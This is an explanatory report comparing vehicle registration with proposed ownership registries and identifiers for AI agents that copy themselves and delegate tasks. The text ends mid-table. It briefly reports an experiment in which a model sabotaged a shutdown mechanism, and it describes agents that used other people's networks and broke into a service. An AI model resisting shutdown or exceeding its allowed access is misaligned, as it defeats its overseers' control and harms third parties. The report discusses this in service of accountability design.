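# Ownership Registries for AI Agents That Copy Themselves and Delegate

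## How car registration works and what an AI agent is

An ownership registry for AI agents would record which person or organisation is responsible for an agent or its actions. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments, with little step-by-step direction from a human. Such a registry for agents in general is still only a proposal, but the idea is more than a century old for cars. The list of earlier British Acts in *The Road Vehicles (Registration and Licensing) Regulations 2002* (2002) begins with the Roads Act 1920.

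*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares tying agents to legal identities with the way plates and registries associate cars with drivers. The comparison is close, but a plate identifies the car's keeper, who may not own the car and may not have been driving it. Finding the driver often depends on somebody answering a letter.

### The parts of a car's registration

The most permanent part is the vehicle identification number (VIN), which identifies the physical vehicle. A rule from the US road-safety agency, NHTSA (2016), requires the manufacturer to give each vehicle a 17-character number. The rule was still in force in January 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Vehicle Identification Number (VIN) Requirements*. The manufacturer must mark the number indelibly on a part that is removed only for repair, or on a plate permanently fixed to such a part. On a passenger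 car, the number must be readable from outside through the glass. No two vehicles built within a 60-year period may have the same number.

The ninth character is a check digit. To calculate it, the manufacturer converts each letter to a number using a fixed table, multiplies every value by a weight for its position, adds the products and divides the sum by 11. The remainder is the check digit, with X standing for 10. In NHTSA's worked example, the products add up to 411, which is 37 times 11 plus 4, so the ninth character is 4. If a clerk miscopies a character, the resulting number will usually fail the check. The method is public, so a forger can also compute a correct check digit, and the check catches only accidental errors.

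A car's title records who owns it. In California, the title is a certificate that may show the registered owner's name and address, the VIN, and any lender with a claim on the vehicle, according to the California DMV's *Titles*. A seller has five days to report the sale to the department. In Britain, the registration document is the V5C. Safe Driving for Life's *The V5C* (2021), a guide from the country's driving-standards agency, warns buyers that the person named on it is responsible for taxing the vehicle but does not necessarily have a legal claim to own it.

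That person is the registered keeper. The 2002 regulations define a keeper as "the person by whom that vehicle is kept", and the registered keeper as whoever the register currently shows as the vehicle's keeper. The authorities use the entry to find out whom to contact, but it does not settle who was at fault. The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency describes the keeper's details as a "first point of contact" for establishing where liability may lie (DVLA, 2022).

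A plate shows which registry entry to look up but doesn't give a name. It is useful because a stranger or a roadside camera can read it as the car goes past. College of Policing's *Automatic number plate recognition (ANPR)* (2013) reminds investigators that camera data tracks a vehicle's movements, not an individual's.

Renewal keeps the record current. Every California registration expires on a set date, and by then the owner must renew it or declare that the car will stay off the road, according to California DMV's *Vehicle Industry Registration Procedures Manual*. In the UK, the vehicle licence, which covers tax, expires instead. Renewing late can cost the registered keeper an extra £80, or £40 if they pay within 28 days of the notice. Police also use the register to identify cars without tax, a roadworthiness test or compulsory insurance.

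### From the plate to a person

When a speed camera in England catches a car speeding, police look up the plate in DVLA's records and within 14 days write to the registered keeper, who has to identify the driver (Avon and Somerset Police, *Speeding offences*). The keeper has 28 days to reply (government guidance, *Speeding penalties*), and the fixed penalty or court summons goes out only after that.

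This procedure is enforceable because section 172 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* (1988) makes it an offence for the keeper not to answer. Keepers have a defence if they did not know who was driving and could not have found out with reasonable diligence. A company must also show that it kept no record of who drove the vehicle and that keeping none was reasonable. So the register provides the keeper's name and address, but identifying the driver often depends on the keeper's separate legal duty to answer.

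A private individual whose parked car has been dented can also use the register. DVLA's *Giving people information from our vehicle record* (2024) says the applicant must submit a form with a £2.50 fee, giving the plate number, the make and model, the place, and the reason for asking. The applicant also sends supporting evidence, such as a photograph of the damage, a repair quote, or the police reference number if there is one. DVLA then gives the name and address of the registered keeper on the day of the incident. The applicant must have "reasonable cause", and the examples in *Request information about a vehicle or its registered keeper from DVLA* include finding out who was responsible for an accident and tracing the keeper of an abandoned vehicle.

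California also controls who may request information from its vehicle register. Under the rule in Justia's *Governmental Entity's Request for Information*, a public body must give its own requester code and an identifying detail such as the plate or VIN. A private requester who wants a home address must cite the law or court rule that requires the department to release it, according to Justia's *California Code of Regulations*.

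The register matters most when the driver has left the scene of an accident. In many accidents nobody needs it, because the driver is still in the car. Section 170 of the British Act, *Duty of driver to stop, report accident and give information or documents*, covers road accidents that injure another person or cause damage, and it puts the duty on the driver personally.

### Owner, keeper and driver

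Suppose a woman in Sacramento buys a car with a bank loan and lends it to her brother. The bank is the "legal owner" because it holds a security interest in the car, which is a right to take it if she does not repay the loan (FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* reproduces the definition). She is the "registered owner", the person the Department of Motor Vehicles has registered as the owner (Counsel Stack's *California § 505*, 1959). Her brother drives the car, but his name is not on the certificate.

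These interests can be transferred separately. Under Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 5751*, she can transfer her interest to someone else while the bank signs the same certificate to show that it is keeping its own. The bank can also ask the department for her address, according to Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023). The word "owner" by itself is ambiguous here because the code's general definition, also on FindLaw, includes a buyer who has possession but is still paying off the loan.

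A finance company might own a van in Leeds that a plumbing firm keeps and an employee drives. The British vehicle register lists the plumbing firm. If the van disappears, the finance company has to ask DVLA for help tracing it, and if a camera catches the van speeding, the police have to ask the firm for the employee's name. Both systems work tolerably well with three parties behind one vehicle, because each has settled which party receives official letters about it.

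### What an AI agent is

The terms are easiest to explain with an ordinary task. Ana wants to spend two nights in Lisbon for under 600 euros and types this request into a travel company's app.

The app is built on a model, which is a very large set of numbers, fitted to text and other data, that turns an input into an output. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) does not count a model alone as an agent. The model becomes part of an agent when programmers add software that gives it memory, a way of planning, and tools such as a web browser or a payment form. The whole system is an agent because it can search, choose and pay.

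When Ana presses enter, the app starts an instance, which is one running copy of the system with her task and its own memory and tools. A thousand other customers may be using the same model at the same time, each through a separate instance, and those instances may behave quite differently because their instructions and histories differ. In the infrastructure paper, Chan and colleagues compare an instance to a running program, to which the operating system gives a process number. They add that instances need not run on separate machines, since one piece of hardware can handle requests from several at once.

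Ana's instance might start one subagent to look for flights and another to compare hotels. A subagent is an agent that another agent has started to do part of its task. It may be another copy of the same system or, as Chan and colleagues point out in the visibility paper, a different agent that the first one could train or program for the job. Each subagent can itself malfunction or come under attack, and someone who wants to stop the original agent may have to stop its subagents too. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that methods for determining when an agent had created a subagent were lacking.

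Four kinds of people or firms are involved in this booking. The developer made the model, though the builders of the surrounding software can count as developers too. The deployer is the travel company, which offers the agent to customers and runs it. The host (called the "compute provider" in the visibility paper) supplies the computers. Ana is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts, and would still be if her assistant had typed the request for her.

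A developer with its own data centres may also be the deployer and host, but different firms can also fill these roles. Microsoft, for instance, has deployed models in its own products that OpenAI developed. A deployer can generally see everything its agent produces, while the airline sees only the requests that reach its own website. It is not obvious which of these parties most resembles a car's keeper, or what should count as one agent.

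### Signatures, certificates and knowing the customer

People trust a number plate partly because it is bolted to a car. A message from Ana's agent to a hotel is not attached to any physical object. The usual substitute online is a digital signature.

To make one, the signer's computer first generates a pair of mathematically linked numbers. The private key stays secret, and the public key can go to anyone. Signing is a calculation that takes the private key and a message *m* and produces a signature *s*. Checking is another calculation, which takes the public key, *m* and *s* and returns yes or no:

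*s* = Sign(private key, *m*)

Verify(public key, *m*, *s*) = yes or no

If anyone changes a single letter of the message, the check fails. A sound scheme also makes it impractical to produce a valid signature without the private key, a protection that a VIN's check digit does not give. A valid signature shows that somebody who had the private key signed the message, but not who that was. Because a key is only a number, it can be copied, and nobody can tell from a signature which holder of the key made it.

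A certificate is a short file stating that a public key belongs to a certain name until a certain date. A certificate authority, an organisation that others already trust, signs it. When somebody opens a bank's website, the browser checks that it recognises the authority, that the name matches the web address, and that the date has not passed. An authority can also cancel a certificate early, for example after a thief has copied the private key. A certificate is only as reliable as the checks the authority makes before signing it. For many websites, the authority confirms only that the applicant controls the web address and does not check who the applicant is.

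Know your customer (KYC) rules concern that last point. They require a business to verify who its customers are before or while serving them. A bank will typically ask a new customer for an identity document and proof of address, and will ask a company who controls it. Chan and colleagues observe that when a service authenticates its users, as banks do, an agent's actions through a user's account are by default attributable to that user. Other services have only a pseudonym for each user. Ana's bank knows who she is when her agent pays for the hotel, but the website where the agent compared prices may have only an email address.

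### What a car has and an agent lacks

Car registration depends on some facts about cars that no legislator had to enact.

A car has one body with the VIN on the metal, so a buyer or a police officer can check the number against the registration document. Safe Driving for Life advises against buying a car if somebody has removed or tampered with the number. Plates are much easier to fake. Lancefield (2025), in *Crackdown on ghost number plates urged over threat to 'national security'*, reported an estimate that up to one in 15 vehicles may have plates designed to evade cameras. The same parliamentary inquiry counted 34,455 registered suppliers of British plates, according to RAC's *Parliamentary group uncovers widespread number plate illegality, putting national security at risk*. One in 15 is an upper estimate, but even a much lower figure would mean that many plates fail to identify their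 vehicles. Still, every false plate is on a real car that police can stop and inspect. An instance of an AI agent has no physical surface to stamp, so any label on it is more data. Chan and colleagues note in the infrastructure paper that people can strip identifying metadata from content and may be able to remove watermarks.

A car is also in one place at a time. Humberside Police explain that criminals clone a car by putting its plate number on another vehicle, and the owner of the genuine car gets the fines. An undated What Car? report describes software that police were developing to find clones by looking for two cars with the same plate travelling at the same time, since one of the two must be false. For an agent, the same identifier appearing in two places at once is not evidence of fraud. Ana's flight search and hotel search may be running on different companies' computers at the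 same time, with her approval. Every instance runs on a machine that somebody owns, but the work can spread over many machines and move between them, and the hotel has no easy way of telling when this happens.

Finally, cars are slow and costly to duplicate. NHTSA classes a manufacturer as high-volume once it makes 1,000 vehicles of a given type in a year. A deployer with enough computing power can start 1,000 instances of an agent in minutes. Each copy uses computing time while it runs, but nobody has to build a factory or wait for parts. Car registration deadlines suit the slower pace of cars. California allows five days to report a sale, and the UK allows 28 days to name a driver. Ana's subagents could start, book her hotel and shut down long before either deadline.

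## Deciding what to register and in whose name

Ana's booking involved one model, one travel app, one customer account and at least three instances (the one that took her request and its two subagents). A registry could have an entry for any of these, or for a long-lived agent that keeps its memory, passwords and tasks for months, such as an assistant that handles all of Ana's travel. The choice affects how many entries there are, how fast they go out of date, and what a hotel could learn by looking one up.

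### Five things a registry could list

Registering models would require the fewest entries. The developer is usually a known company, and a fault in a model may affect every agent built on it. But the same model can run inside thousands of products, so its name in a log does not show who was using it. Some developers also publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up the model), which anyone can then alter and run. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a published OpenAI model that outsiders altered to remove most of its guardrails. OpenAI does not run the altered version and cannot switch it off.

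Regulators are more familiar with deployed products, such as the travel app. If the app has a dangerous fault, an authority can order the company to withdraw it. A registry entry for the app would lead to the travel company but not to Ana, and it would not distinguish her agent from a stranger's.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose giving each instance, roughly one chat session, its own identifier. If a client complains about an instance that has malfunctioned or been hijacked, the deployer can use the identifier to find that instance and stop it while the others keep running. But instances are numerous and often short-lived, and deployers cannot always tell when a new one begins. A user could feed the outputs of two instances into a third system at home, and the deployer would not know that the third system existed.

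A long-lived agent builds up a history that others can check, including past incidents, and it can have its own spending limit. People who talk about registering "an agent" probably mostly have this kind in mind. However, many agents finish their work in minutes, and it is hard to tell whether a long-lived one is still the same agent after its owner has changed most of its parts.

The last option is to register the owner's account and let it cover every agent the owner runs. The entry stays valid when an instance shuts down. But it can't distinguish between the owner's agents because, as Chan and colleagues note, user accounts only separate the activities of different users. If one of Ana's agents starts sending spam, a website that can identify only her account must block all of her agents or none.

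### Counting the entries

Arbel and colleagues open with a story set in 2030. Somebody accepts a prompt on their phone to speed up their home internet connection. An AI agent then makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's network service, and works with a cluster of small open-source agents that examine nearby access points. Three months later, two FBI agents visit because the home network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's. The log contains the name of an AI agent that nobody will claim, and the small open-source agents shut down months ago.

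The table counts only the original agent and its 17 copies. It assumes that a million customers each make one such request a day through the same product, that each has one account and one long-lived agent, and that the product and model do not change.

| Unit of registration | One request | A million requests in a day | Total after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deployed product | 1 | 1 | 1 |
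| Instance | 18 | 18 million | 6.57 billion |
| Long-lived agent | 1 | 1 million | 1 million |
| Owner's account | 1 | 1 million | 1 million |

Eighteen million entries a day is about 208 every second, not counting the other companies' agents. Computers could probably handle the load. Arbel and colleagues point out that browsers already check website certificates billions of times a day. But those checks only read a record, whereas a new entry is a claim about who is responsible, and somebody has to verify it. If 18 entries all name the same owner, the last 17 add no new information about who that owner is.

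In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) nevertheless propose that an agent be allowed to copy itself only if the copy receives its own entry, listed under the agent that made it. Each copy could then have its own limits, and an owner could cancel one copy without affecting the others.

The central register would be cheaper if it listed only owners and long-lived agents that can spend money or sign contracts, with instance numbers kept in the deployers' logs. Someone harmed by an agent's twelfth copy could give that copy's number to the deployer, which would look up the owner. This depends on the deployer keeping its logs and responding to the request, much as identifying a speeding driver depends on the car's registered keeper. For most purposes, this seems better than a central register with 6.57 billion entries.

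### Thin and thick identity

The right unit to register also depends on whom the law is trying to influence. Arbel and colleagues use "thin identity" for a link between an AI system's action and a human principal, and compare it to banks' know-your-customer rules. They use "thick identity" for telling AI agents apart by sorting them into lasting units, each with stable, coherent goals, so that legal penalties fall on the agent that misbehaved.

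Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity will not be enough. If a Walmart employee went on a killing spree and the law could punish only Walmart, the person best placed to prevent the killings would go unpunished. Likewise, an agent's owner may take reasonable care and still be unable to predict or watch every decision the agent makes. They therefore propose a new kind of company, run by agents, so that the law can take money and computing power from the agent itself.

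Penalties of this kind have to reach the right target. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and suppose that Anna always gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is happy whenever either succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to everything, and the law would do better to treat the two as one.

This argument depends on agents responding to penalties. Arbel and colleagues note that agents already work around obstacles and costs, and they built a simulation in which language models adjust to changing legal payoffs. The simulation suggests that a model can take a penalty into account when it learns of one. It is weaker evidence that an agent halfway through a long task would know about a possible fine and hold back because of it. An ownership registry needs only thin identity, so its basic function doesn't depend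 on whether agents respond to penalties.

Arbel and colleagues list six difficulties in telling agents apart. Some of them affect thin identity as well.

The 17 copies are a swarm. Arbel and colleagues would decide whether they are one agent or many by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, which are very hard to find in a swarm. The number of agents does not matter for thin identity if every copy can be traced to the same owner.

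Agents built on different companies' models can also cooperate, and it is unclear whether to count them by model, by instance or by shared goal. Such cooperation is a problem for thin identity too, because the agents may have different owners and the harm may come from a plan that no single owner's agent made.

An agent might receive new weights, then new instructions, then a new memory, until nothing of the original is left. This is the puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, whose planks are all replaced one by one. Philosophers don't agree on when the old agent ends, but a registry can adopt a rule, for example that an entry continues for as long as the same owner renews it.

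Because agents can be created and destroyed quickly, it is hard to find one test of persistence that suits both an agent that lasts a few minutes and one that lasts years. The evidence needed to trace an agent's owner may also disappear with the agent.

When an agent copies itself, it can be unclear which copy is the original, especially if each has only part of the original's memory. It is also unclear whether an agent treats its copies as itself. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when they were told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. But the models were also told, in the same prompt, that they would never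 run again, which may explain the increase just as well. For thin identity, it is enough to have a rule that a copy belongs to the original's owner until somebody records a transfer.

Finally, nobody can yet read an agent's goals from its weights, and two agents that behave alike may have different goals. Thin identity does not require reading goals, but owners may try to hide. Arbel and colleagues observe that anyone who runs an agent risks liability and so has a reason to want its actions to be hard to trace. Starting another instance is also far easier than setting up a shell company.

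### Whose name goes on the record

The owner of record should be someone who can prevent harm, because pressure on anyone else changes little, and someone the authorities can find. It also helps if the owner earns money from the agent, because that income can pay for precautions.

The developer can fix faults that affect every copy of a model, is usually easy to find, and earns fees from its use. But it doesn't choose Ana's task, and once it has published the weights it may not know who is running them. Naming the developer on every entry would also help an investigator very little, since millions of entries would carry the same few names.

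The user chooses the task and gets the hotel room. Naming the user makes sense when they tell an agent to run a scam, but less sense when the agent malfunctions in a way they could not have noticed, as in the network story, where the person had only tapped "Yes". There are also many users, and verifying them all takes work and creates privacy risks.

The host is a useful emergency contact because it can shut off the computers an agent runs on and has a physical address. But it would be a poor choice for registered owner, since it may be renting machines to a deployer whose customers it has never dealt with, and one agent's work may be spread over several hosts.

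Another option is to register the agent to whoever holds the controlling key, the private key that authorises the agent's actions. Anyone can check a signature made with the key, but a thief can copy it, and the holder may not be a person. In the scheme that Arbel and colleagues propose, the human owner hands the master key to an AI manager, so a rule that named the keyholder would name an AI agent. They avoid this by also requiring a disclosed human owner.

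The remaining candidate is the deployer, which runs the agent, can stop it, deals with customers and charges them. Chan and colleagues describe how a deployer could respond when an agent malfunctions and disrupts several websites. Each website reports the same identifier to the deployer, which investigates, shuts the agent down if necessary and tells the user.

The deployer is therefore the best default owner of record, and the closest match to a car's registered keeper. Someone who runs an agent without a deployer, on their own or rented computers, should register it in their own name. If one company runs a system for a second company, which modifies it and offers it to the public, the second company should be the owner of record because it made the changes and deals with the users. Its entry should name the first company.

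The deployer would also have to know who its user was and disclose the name when the law required it. Arbel and colleagues compare their version of this to a card payment, where the shop checks that the card is valid and only the bank knows whose it is. Being on the record would not by itself put the deployer at fault, just as being registered as a car's keeper does not by itself put someone at fault.

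A company's name may still not be enough to get an agent stopped outside working hours. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, is developing an internal registry of the agents that public bodies deploy and the officers responsible for them, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). Member of parliament Tin Pei Ling proposed a national registry in November 2026, and the government is assessing whether the country may eventually need one.

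### What an entry should contain

A workable minimum would be:

- the owner's verified legal name and address, and a contact who can stop the agent at any hour
- the agent's identifier and current public key
- the product and model version it runs on, and the deployer's name if the owner is someone else
- any limits on what it may do
- its status (active, suspended or retired), with the date of each change
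- links to the entry of the agent that created it and to any previous owner.

Arbel and colleagues would let an entry set specific limits, for example that an agent may commit its owner to at most $10,000, in one market, until a certain date. A seller could then check the agent's authority as well as its identity. Chan and colleagues would add links to a list of past incidents and to the system card, a document describing a system's properties and test results. Such links need upkeep. They found that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the card it had published with the first.

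Not all of this has to be public. Blycha and colleagues would limit the public register to an agent's identity and its main legal events, such as registration and changes of ownership, and keep the detailed log private. People could search by agent but not by a person's name, which would make it harder for a stranger to list all the agents Ana runs.

#### Sale, modification and retirement

Californians have five days to report selling a car, and an agent could make thousands of purchases in that time. Arbel and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, borrowed from land registration, under which a change of ownership takes effect only once it is on the public record. The seller would stay responsible until then, which would be a strong reason to report the sale promptly.

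Selling an agent also differs from selling a car because the seller can keep a copy. The registry should cancel the old key and issue a new one to the buyer, or the seller could go on acting in the buyer's name. Any copy the seller keeps needs its own entry. The registry should also keep the agent's history after the sale. Identity Digital, a company that runs internet domains, has submitted a draft standard called DNSid to the internet's main standards body. It is meant to let people trace who is accountable for an agent even after its key or domain owner changes, according to Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*.

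Chan and colleagues suggest rules for modifications that a registry could adapt. A fine-tuned system (one trained further on new data) gets a new system identifier linked to the old one, because its behaviour may have changed. A saved session that a user reopens keeps its identifier, because its history still helps to explain what it does. When a session splits into two branches, each branch gets a new identifier linked to their common ancestor. Users can defeat these links by pasting an old session's text into a new one. A deployer could look for this by comparing a customer's sessions, but Chan and colleagues think such an invasive measure may be appropriate only where the stakes are high.

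When an owner retires an agent, they should cancel its keys and mark its entry as closed. The registry should keep the entry, since the investigators in the network story arrived three months late and a lawsuit might start years later. A sensible minimum would be to keep it for as long as a victim can still sue.

### Which agents could be exempt

Arbel and colleagues would eventually require registration for all AI systems that take actions affecting the public. They also describe a lighter version for high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, and for activities such as driving, where an agent may injure a stranger. Chan and colleagues are more cautious and recommend limited experiments. They think identifiers would be most useful in cases such as large payments and contact with humans, and that services should still admit agents without identifiers.

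An exemption works best if it depends on what an agent is able to do. An agent that summarises files on its owner's laptop could safely go unregistered, and so could one that a researcher runs on a sealed-off test network. The ability to make payments or contact humans should count against an exemption, and so should access to outsiders' systems, because the agents in the network story got into trouble by logging in to other people's equipment without needing to pay or talk to anybody.

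Any spending threshold should apply to the combined spending of an owner's agents. If the registry exempted each agent that spent less than €1,000, an agent and its 17 copies could spend €999 each, or €17,982 in total, without any of them needing an entry.

### What the EU's database records

The EU's AI Act provides for a mostly public register of AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 71* page. The Act lists certain uses of AI as high-risk. The provider (normally the developer) must register itself and a high-risk system before putting the system on the market, according to the Commission's *Article 49* page, as amended to July 2026. It must also register a system that has a listed use but that it has judged not to be high-risk. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a non-public section, and systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers.

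The European Commission's *Annex VIII* page lists the contents of an entry for a high-risk system, including the provider's name and contact details, the system's trade name and intended purpose, a short description of its data and operating logic, and the countries where it is available. The provider must keep the entry up to date, including whether the system is in service, withdrawn or recalled.

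This register lists products, so the agent with 17 copies would have a single entry, and only if its use was on the high-risk list. A home network assistant or a travel agent like Ana's probably would not be registered. The required fields do not include a public key, an instance number or a user's name. A victim who already knew the product's name could find its provider, but the register would not show who had been running the agent that caused the harm.

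Public authorities are a partial exception. Before using most kinds of high-risk system, they must register themselves and their use of it, and their entry includes a link to the provider's. Private deployers don't have to do this. A registry for agents could use the same pair of linked entries, one for the product and one for whoever runs it, and require the second from companies as well.

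## Choosing an identifier that links actions to an owner

A hotel can use the travel company's registry entry only if it can link a particular message to that entry. A number plate links a car to its entry, and an agent similarly needs an identifier that it can attach to its messages. Proposed identifiers range from a label for one chat session to a number backed by a security chip.

### What a signature does and doesn't prove

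Suppose a hotel receives a signed booking from Ana's agent. To trace it to Ana, someone has to establish which key signed it, which identifier the key belongs to, which registry entry the identifier belongs to, and that the person named in the entry is answerable for the agent. A computer can quickly check the signature, and a certificate can connect the key to the identifier. The last step depends on people. Someone must have checked Ana's passport or a company's registration and recorded the result honestly, and a law or contract must make Ana or the company responsible.

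In their 2024 paper on IDs, Chan and colleagues list four conditions for trusting an agent's ID. The ID must arrive unaltered, it must come from its claimed author, it must belong to the agent that presents it, and the recipient must trust the author. They suggest an encrypted connection to meet the first condition, a digital signature for the second, and a cryptographic link between the ID and each of the agent's outputs for the third. They don't address the fourth. They also note that an ID can pass every check and still contain mistakes.

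### Instance identifiers

The instance identifiers in that paper have two parts, written *system_identifier:instance_identifier*. Every instance of a product shares the first part, and the second is unique to one instance. The deployer issues the identifier and sends it with each request the agent makes to an outside service.

The identifier does not normally include the user's name. Chan and colleagues think it may be appropriate to attach a user's identity only where the stakes are high, such as when a company uses an AI system to control critical infrastructure, and that perhaps only government authorities should see it. If the identifier doesn't include the user's identity, an investigator would have to ask the deployer which account the instance belonged to.

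Revocation has no formal procedure. The deployer shuts down the instance, and services refuse requests that carry its identifier. This is still better than cancelling an access token (the password-like code a service gives to software), because a cancelled token blocks the agent at only one service, and the agent can sign up at another.

People who run agents on their own computers have no deployer to issue the identifier. Chan and colleagues suggest giving them identifiers through an automatic service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues free website certificates. But the service would need a separate identity check before anyone could trace an identifier to an owner.

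### Pseudonyms with a registry behind them

In 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and investigators eventually traced them to OpenAI. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that later attackers could hide their tracks better. They report a design from a workshop in August 2026, where 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators discussed infrastructure for agents.

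The design uses a pairwise pseudonymous identifier (PPID). An agent gets one by registering with a third-party registry, which ties the PPID to a legal person. A hotel that sees the PPID does not learn the person's name, but it can send the registry a request if something goes wrong.

In existing login systems, "pairwise" means that each website receives a different identifier for the same user. One common method is

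PPID = H(website, account number, secret)

where H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short value that is impractical to reverse unless the possible inputs are few enough to guess. Only the issuer has the secret. The hotel sees the same value each time Ana's agent returns, but the hotel and the airline cannot match their records by comparing values.

The PPID comes with an agent profile, which the agent's side files in advance. The profile lists the models the agent uses, the tests run on them, the agent's provider and principal, what the agent may do, and who approved those permissions. Other fields depend on the industry. A hotel could answer a routine question without checking any of this, confirm that a PPID exists before accepting a booking, and ask for proof of authority before a large transfer.

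Hadfield and colleagues say the system could start with voluntary adoption of existing and proposed standards, without a new law or government body. Those standards already let an owner grant an agent narrow permissions and cancel them. The PPID itself would also need a cancellation procedure. The simplest would be for the registry to stop confirming the PPID, though this works only if services check it again after the first visit.

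### Names based on web domains

The Agent Name Service (ANS) builds agent names on ordinary web domains. ANS's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* gives the example ans://v1.0.0.payments.example.com, where v1.0.0 is the agent's version number and payments.example.com is a web address.

According to It's FOSS, an applicant must pass the same automated checks as someone requesting a website certificate. The applicant typically proves control of the domain by placing a value chosen by the checker in the domain's records. The agent then receives an identity certificate and can prove to another agent that it has the matching private key.

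Every registration, renewal and revocation goes into a log that is designed to make later edits detectable. The log's software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. For four entries:

root = H( H(H(*e*₁), H(*e*₂)), H(H(*e*₃), H(*e*₄)) )

Changing *e*₂ would change the root, so anyone who kept the old root could detect the edit. The operator can prove that an entry is in a log of a million by supplying only about 20 hashes. A separate tool can check these records without contacting the registry.

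ANS is further along than most of its rivals. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, took it on in November 2026 with the support of 11 organisations. By then, GoDaddy, which sells domain names, had been running a version for months. Another project's directory of agents can already verify ANS identities. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the specification, has a GoDaddy employee as its lead author. The current specification consists of seven documents, and the published versions are still drafts.

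CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* describes several competing schemes based on domain names and mentions the domain industry's commercial interest in them. DNSid, the draft from Identity Digital, is also based on domain names.

A valid ANS certificate leads to whoever controls the domain. That may be enough for a large travel company, but a private registrant's details are often hidden from the public, and the company that sold the domain may not have checked them carefully. ANS also supports Legal Entity Identifiers, according to the Linux Foundation. These 20-character codes identify companies in financial markets and lead to a public record of their names and addresses. Somebody would still have to check that the agent's operator was entitled to use the code. Ana probably has neither a domain nor a Legal Entity Identifier, so her agent would appear under the travel company's name.

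### Identities tied to hardware

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a registry in which the strongest identities each require a physical device. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that an individual has submitted to the internet's main standards body, and is not a standard. The latest version is dated 27 October 2026 and expires on 30 April 2027.

One central registry would hold the records, and competing registrars would enrol agents. Each identifier is a random string of 20 consonants, such as id-qkckh-xxtcw-cxbvp-gpskg. The 19 permitted letters allow 19²⁰, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵, combinations. Drake leaves out vowels because identifiers that spelled words would give people a reason to collect the attractive ones.

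The highest of five tiers uses a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip in many computers that stores private keys and keeps them from leaving. The manufacturer has certified one key inside the chip. At enrolment, the registrar checks that certificate and encrypts a random value so that only this chip can decrypt it. The chip uses the value to authenticate its replies while it creates a signing key. This proves that the new key was made inside the same chip. The registrar then hashes the chip's certified public key and sends the hash to the central registry, which rejects it if the chip has ever backed another identity.

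The second tier works similarly with a physical security token or smart card. The next two accept keys in secure enclaves and keys that a cloud company protects. Neither kind of key counts as proof of a separate physical device. The lowest tier accepts an ordinary software key.

The link to each action is unusually strict. The agent receives an access token that lasts about five minutes, and it must sign every request with the key named in that token, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. The signature covers the request's web address, a hash of its contents and a one-time random number, and by default it is valid for about a minute.

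But this registry would not record owners. Under the draft, human operators are "accommodated but not required," and the central registry may not include an operator's contact details in an agent's record. A registrar may collect those details, or a law may require it to. No official can cancel an identity; only someone with an active key can retire it, although services can refuse to deal with it. These choices protect agents from arbitrary exclusion, but they make the design a poor ownership registry on its own.

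Deployment is at an early stage. The registrar is in beta, and Drake also operates both services listed as accepting its identities. The central registry can create and check records but does not yet implement the other commands for managing identities. The TPM enrolment procedure described above has run only in a proof of concept on four chips.

### Identifiers on blockchains

An owner can create a decentralised identifier (DID) without an issuer by generating a pair of keys and deriving the identifier from the public one. Looking up the identifier returns a document with the current public keys and contact addresses. This document is often stored on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain.

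*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi et al., 2026) argues that central issuers are a poor fit for agents that people copy and retire very quickly, across platforms that don't trust each other. It proposes combining a decentralized identifier (DID) with a hash of the agent's model, a record of its usual behaviour, and a signed, time-limited delegation from a human. The hash and behaviour record are meant to reveal when somebody has secretly swapped the model. An ownership registry would mainly need the delegation.

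The delegation reveals no more about the human than the human's own identifier does. Ramil and colleagues would let people use existing logins or simple DIDs. If the human has only a DID, an investigator who follows the delegation finds only another key.

ERC-8004, a specification for the Ethereum blockchain that has been in use since early 2026, has the same problem. Each agent's entry is a transferable digital token that points to a file describing the agent and how to reach it. Whoever controls the Ethereum account that holds the token controls the entry. Separate registries store clients' feedback and the results of outside checks. Anyone can register by paying a transaction fee, and an account is only a number derived from a key. To identify the person who controls the account, police would probably need help from a cryptocurrency exchange that had verified that person's identity.

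### State-issued IDs

Estonia plans to issue state IDs for agents. It already gives residents identity cards with cryptographic keys for logging in and signing documents. A state with such cards could let residents use them to sign an agent's registration, so the entry would name a person whose identity an official had checked.

Linking each agent to its owner's Estonian ID would be the most direct way to prevent false names. It would work less well for a foreign visitor's agent, unless other countries recognised the ID or Estonia accepted foreign identity documents. It would also give one government a list of its residents' agents, so privacy would depend heavily on who could search it.

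### The schemes compared

The table shows the schemes with enough technical detail to compare.

| Scheme | What it names | Who issues it | Link to an action | Route to an owner | Revocation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance identifier | One instance | Deployer | Deployer attaches it to requests and can sign it | Ask the deployer | Deployer stops the instance; services block it | Framework from 2024 |
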